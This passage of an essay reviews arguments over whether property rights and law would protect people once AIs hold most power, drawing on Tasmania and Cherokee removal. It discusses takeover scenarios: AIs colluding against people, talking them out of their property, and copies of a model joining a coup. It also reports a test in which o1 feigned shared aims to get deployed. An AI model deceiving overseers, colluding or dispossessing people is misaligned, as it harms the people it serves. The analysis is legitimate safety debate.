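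Assadi's clearest example of a conquest that benefited the conquerors is Tasmania, where British colonists killed most of the Aboriginal population in the 1820s and 1830s and exiled most of the survivors to Flinders Island. The survivors' descendants live in Tasmania today. Assadi attributes the conquest partly to the lack of a shared legal system, although one officially existed. Around 1830 the governor distributed painted boards showing a colonist hanged for murdering an Aboriginal man and an Aboriginal man hanged for murdering a colonist. The authorities hanged Aboriginal men but never tried a colonist for killing an Aboriginal person.

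| Group | Who else had reason to fear the precedent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Retirees | Nearly all workers | Mostly keep their property |
| Small shareholders, strong courts | Larger investors | Mostly keep their property |
| Japanese Americans, 1942 | Few people of other descent | Many lost homes and businesses |
| Cherokee, 1830s | Other tribes, but few voters | Lost their land in the east |
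| Aboriginal Tasmanians | No colonists | Lost their land, and most died |

Protection thus seems to depend less on whether the law formally covers a group than on whether powerful people think they need the law to protect that group. Humans would then be in danger, because the line between humans and AIs is at least as clear as any line between people of different ancestry. Mixed ownership might blur that line, because if people kept their savings in funds that AIs also invested in, anyone who wanted to rob the people would first have to work out which owners were human. But the German registers show that a determined government can do that.

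Filan worried that one theft could set off others. Suppose each powerful AI has a 0.5% chance of trying to take people's property, a figure he offered only for illustration. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is 63%. Assadi replied that the other AIs might stop it to protect the system, as the United States should have stopped the settlers moving onto Cherokee land.

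### A law for AIs only

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AIs might want property rights but see no reason those rights would extend to people. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they point out that people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer is a thief. Similarly, one AI could watch another take people's land and still trust it to keep its bargains with AIs. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions, which the mice make by running across a board marked with options. Nobody can say when or how that arrangement would end, but it is easy to guess that the humans would soon be in charge.

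The hen is a strong example because the line between hens and people is so clear, but it leaves out how property systems begin. Hens never held property under a legal system that farmers also relied on, but AIs would start out in an economy where people own nearly everything. Assadi compares people to a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's contracts or software, but Amazon does not take his cart. That is true, but Amazon doesn't control the police, whereas AIs would in the future that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

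Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who later helped to write Claude's constitution, makes a similar objection, that Hanson assumes too readily that the law will still restrain AIs once they have most of the "hard power", meaning the means to use force. A reader of his essay replied that AIs need not act as one group. The reader's analogy was that clever people could presumably defeat everyone else in a fight, but have never formed an army because they don't choose their friends or enemies by cleverness. But clever people also have less clever parents and friends, and no obvious mark separates them from the rest. Another reader doubted that disunity among AIs would help much if none of them cared about people.

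AIs would still need to make deals with one another to exclude people. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they could inspect each other's code, or jointly build a new AI that both sides trusted to enforce a deal. Assadi doubts that this would remove every obstacle, because neural networks are largely opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in the enforcer. But most of the obstacles he lists would make it harder for AIs to agree on anything, including a common defence of human property.

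AIs could also dispossess people without breaking the law. *On owning galaxies*, an online essay, warns that a far more intelligent AI could get people to sign away their property in a legally binding way. The Cherokee lost their eastern lands partly in this way. In 1835 a small group without authority from the Cherokee government signed a treaty giving up the lands, and the US Senate ratified it. Courts can cancel contracts that one side was not competent to understand, as they do for children, but someone would have to judge when people lacked that competence, and the judge would probably be another AI. AIs with political power could also tax land so heavily that no human owner could afford to keep any.

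All of this assumes that there are several AIs. A single dominant AI would have no reason to fear setting a precedent, and both Grace and Assadi accept that law would then be of little use. Assadi puts the chance of runaway improvement that might produce such a system at 5 to 10%. He also puts the risk of extinction, or something comparable, at around 5 to 10% if governments give AIs property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These numbers are guesses, and they don't show a drawback of his proposal. He expects AIs to own most of the world's property eventually, and owners that rich would be hard for anyone else to restrain.

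### AI that obeys the law

Hanson and Assadi rely on each AI's self-interest to keep it within the law. The alternative is to build AI that obeys the law whether or not doing so serves its interests. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Jack Boeglin (2026) argues that lawyers have focused too much on using law to penalize AI's mistakes. He wants developers to also train AI on the solutions that courts and legislatures have already worked out for people.

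In his example, a user asks an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a day when the Indianapolis 500 has pushed the price to $1,000. The law on people who act for others covers vague instructions like this in detail. The assistant should consider what the user probably wants the room for. It should not choose a worse hotel because its developer earns a higher commission there, and it should not blackmail the hotelier for a discount even if the user wouldn't mind.

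Boeglin thinks law is well suited to machine learning because statutes and decided cases provide a huge number of worked examples, and because lawyers agree more often about what is legal than people do about what is right. Appeal courts in the United States uphold more than 90% of the decisions they review from federal trial courts. Law also has a better claim to public acceptance in a democracy than a list of values written by a company. Compliance with law is easier to check, too. Grace observed that an inspector can much more easily find out whether a company gives its workers their breaks than whether its policy on breaks reflects good values.

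Two of Boeglin's replies to critics would not carry over to a superintelligence. Some critics object that an AI which tried to obey every law could hardly do anything. Boeglin answers that it could focus on avoiding serious risks under laws that authorities regularly enforce with real penalties. This is sensible for an assistant that books hotels, but an AI powerful enough to ignore the authorities could apply the same rule and conclude that hardly any laws still counted. Others object that law leaves many choices open. Boeglin answers that AI will nearly always be acting for some person or company whose wishes can settle those choices. He concedes that fully independent AIs would be a much greater worry, and the AIs in Hanson's and Assadi's proposals would be independent.

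The most serious objection is that an AI can understand the law without caring about it. Boeglin himself describes a 2024 test in which researchers told o1, an OpenAI model, to maximize economic growth "at all cost" and had it submit a plan to a fictional city planner who cared most about sustainability. The model decided to pretend to share the planner's aims so that the planner would deploy it. It could plan this deception only because it understood what the planner wanted. The agents in the simulated market could all read the ban on collusion, but the ban did not reliably change what they did. Training on court decisions could produce a model that predicts judges' rulings very well, but that skill is as useful for evading taxes as for giving honest tax advice.

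Boeglin says that a well-controlled AI must adopt human aims as its own, but he relies on the training methods that developers already use for other values to achieve this. If those methods can make an AI care about anything, law may be a good choice. People would also have to keep control of legislation, since an AI that never broke a law could still campaign to change one.

AI that cared about the law would remove much of the difficulty in Hanson's argument, because it could enforce people's rights against other AIs even after people had become weak. Civilians already depend on soldiers in a similar way. Soldiers in most countries have the weapons to overthrow the government, but in many countries they never try, partly because they think it would be wrong and partly because each expects the others to refuse. An army of copies of one AI model would lack the second safeguard, because if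 one copy were willing to join a coup, the rest probably would be too.
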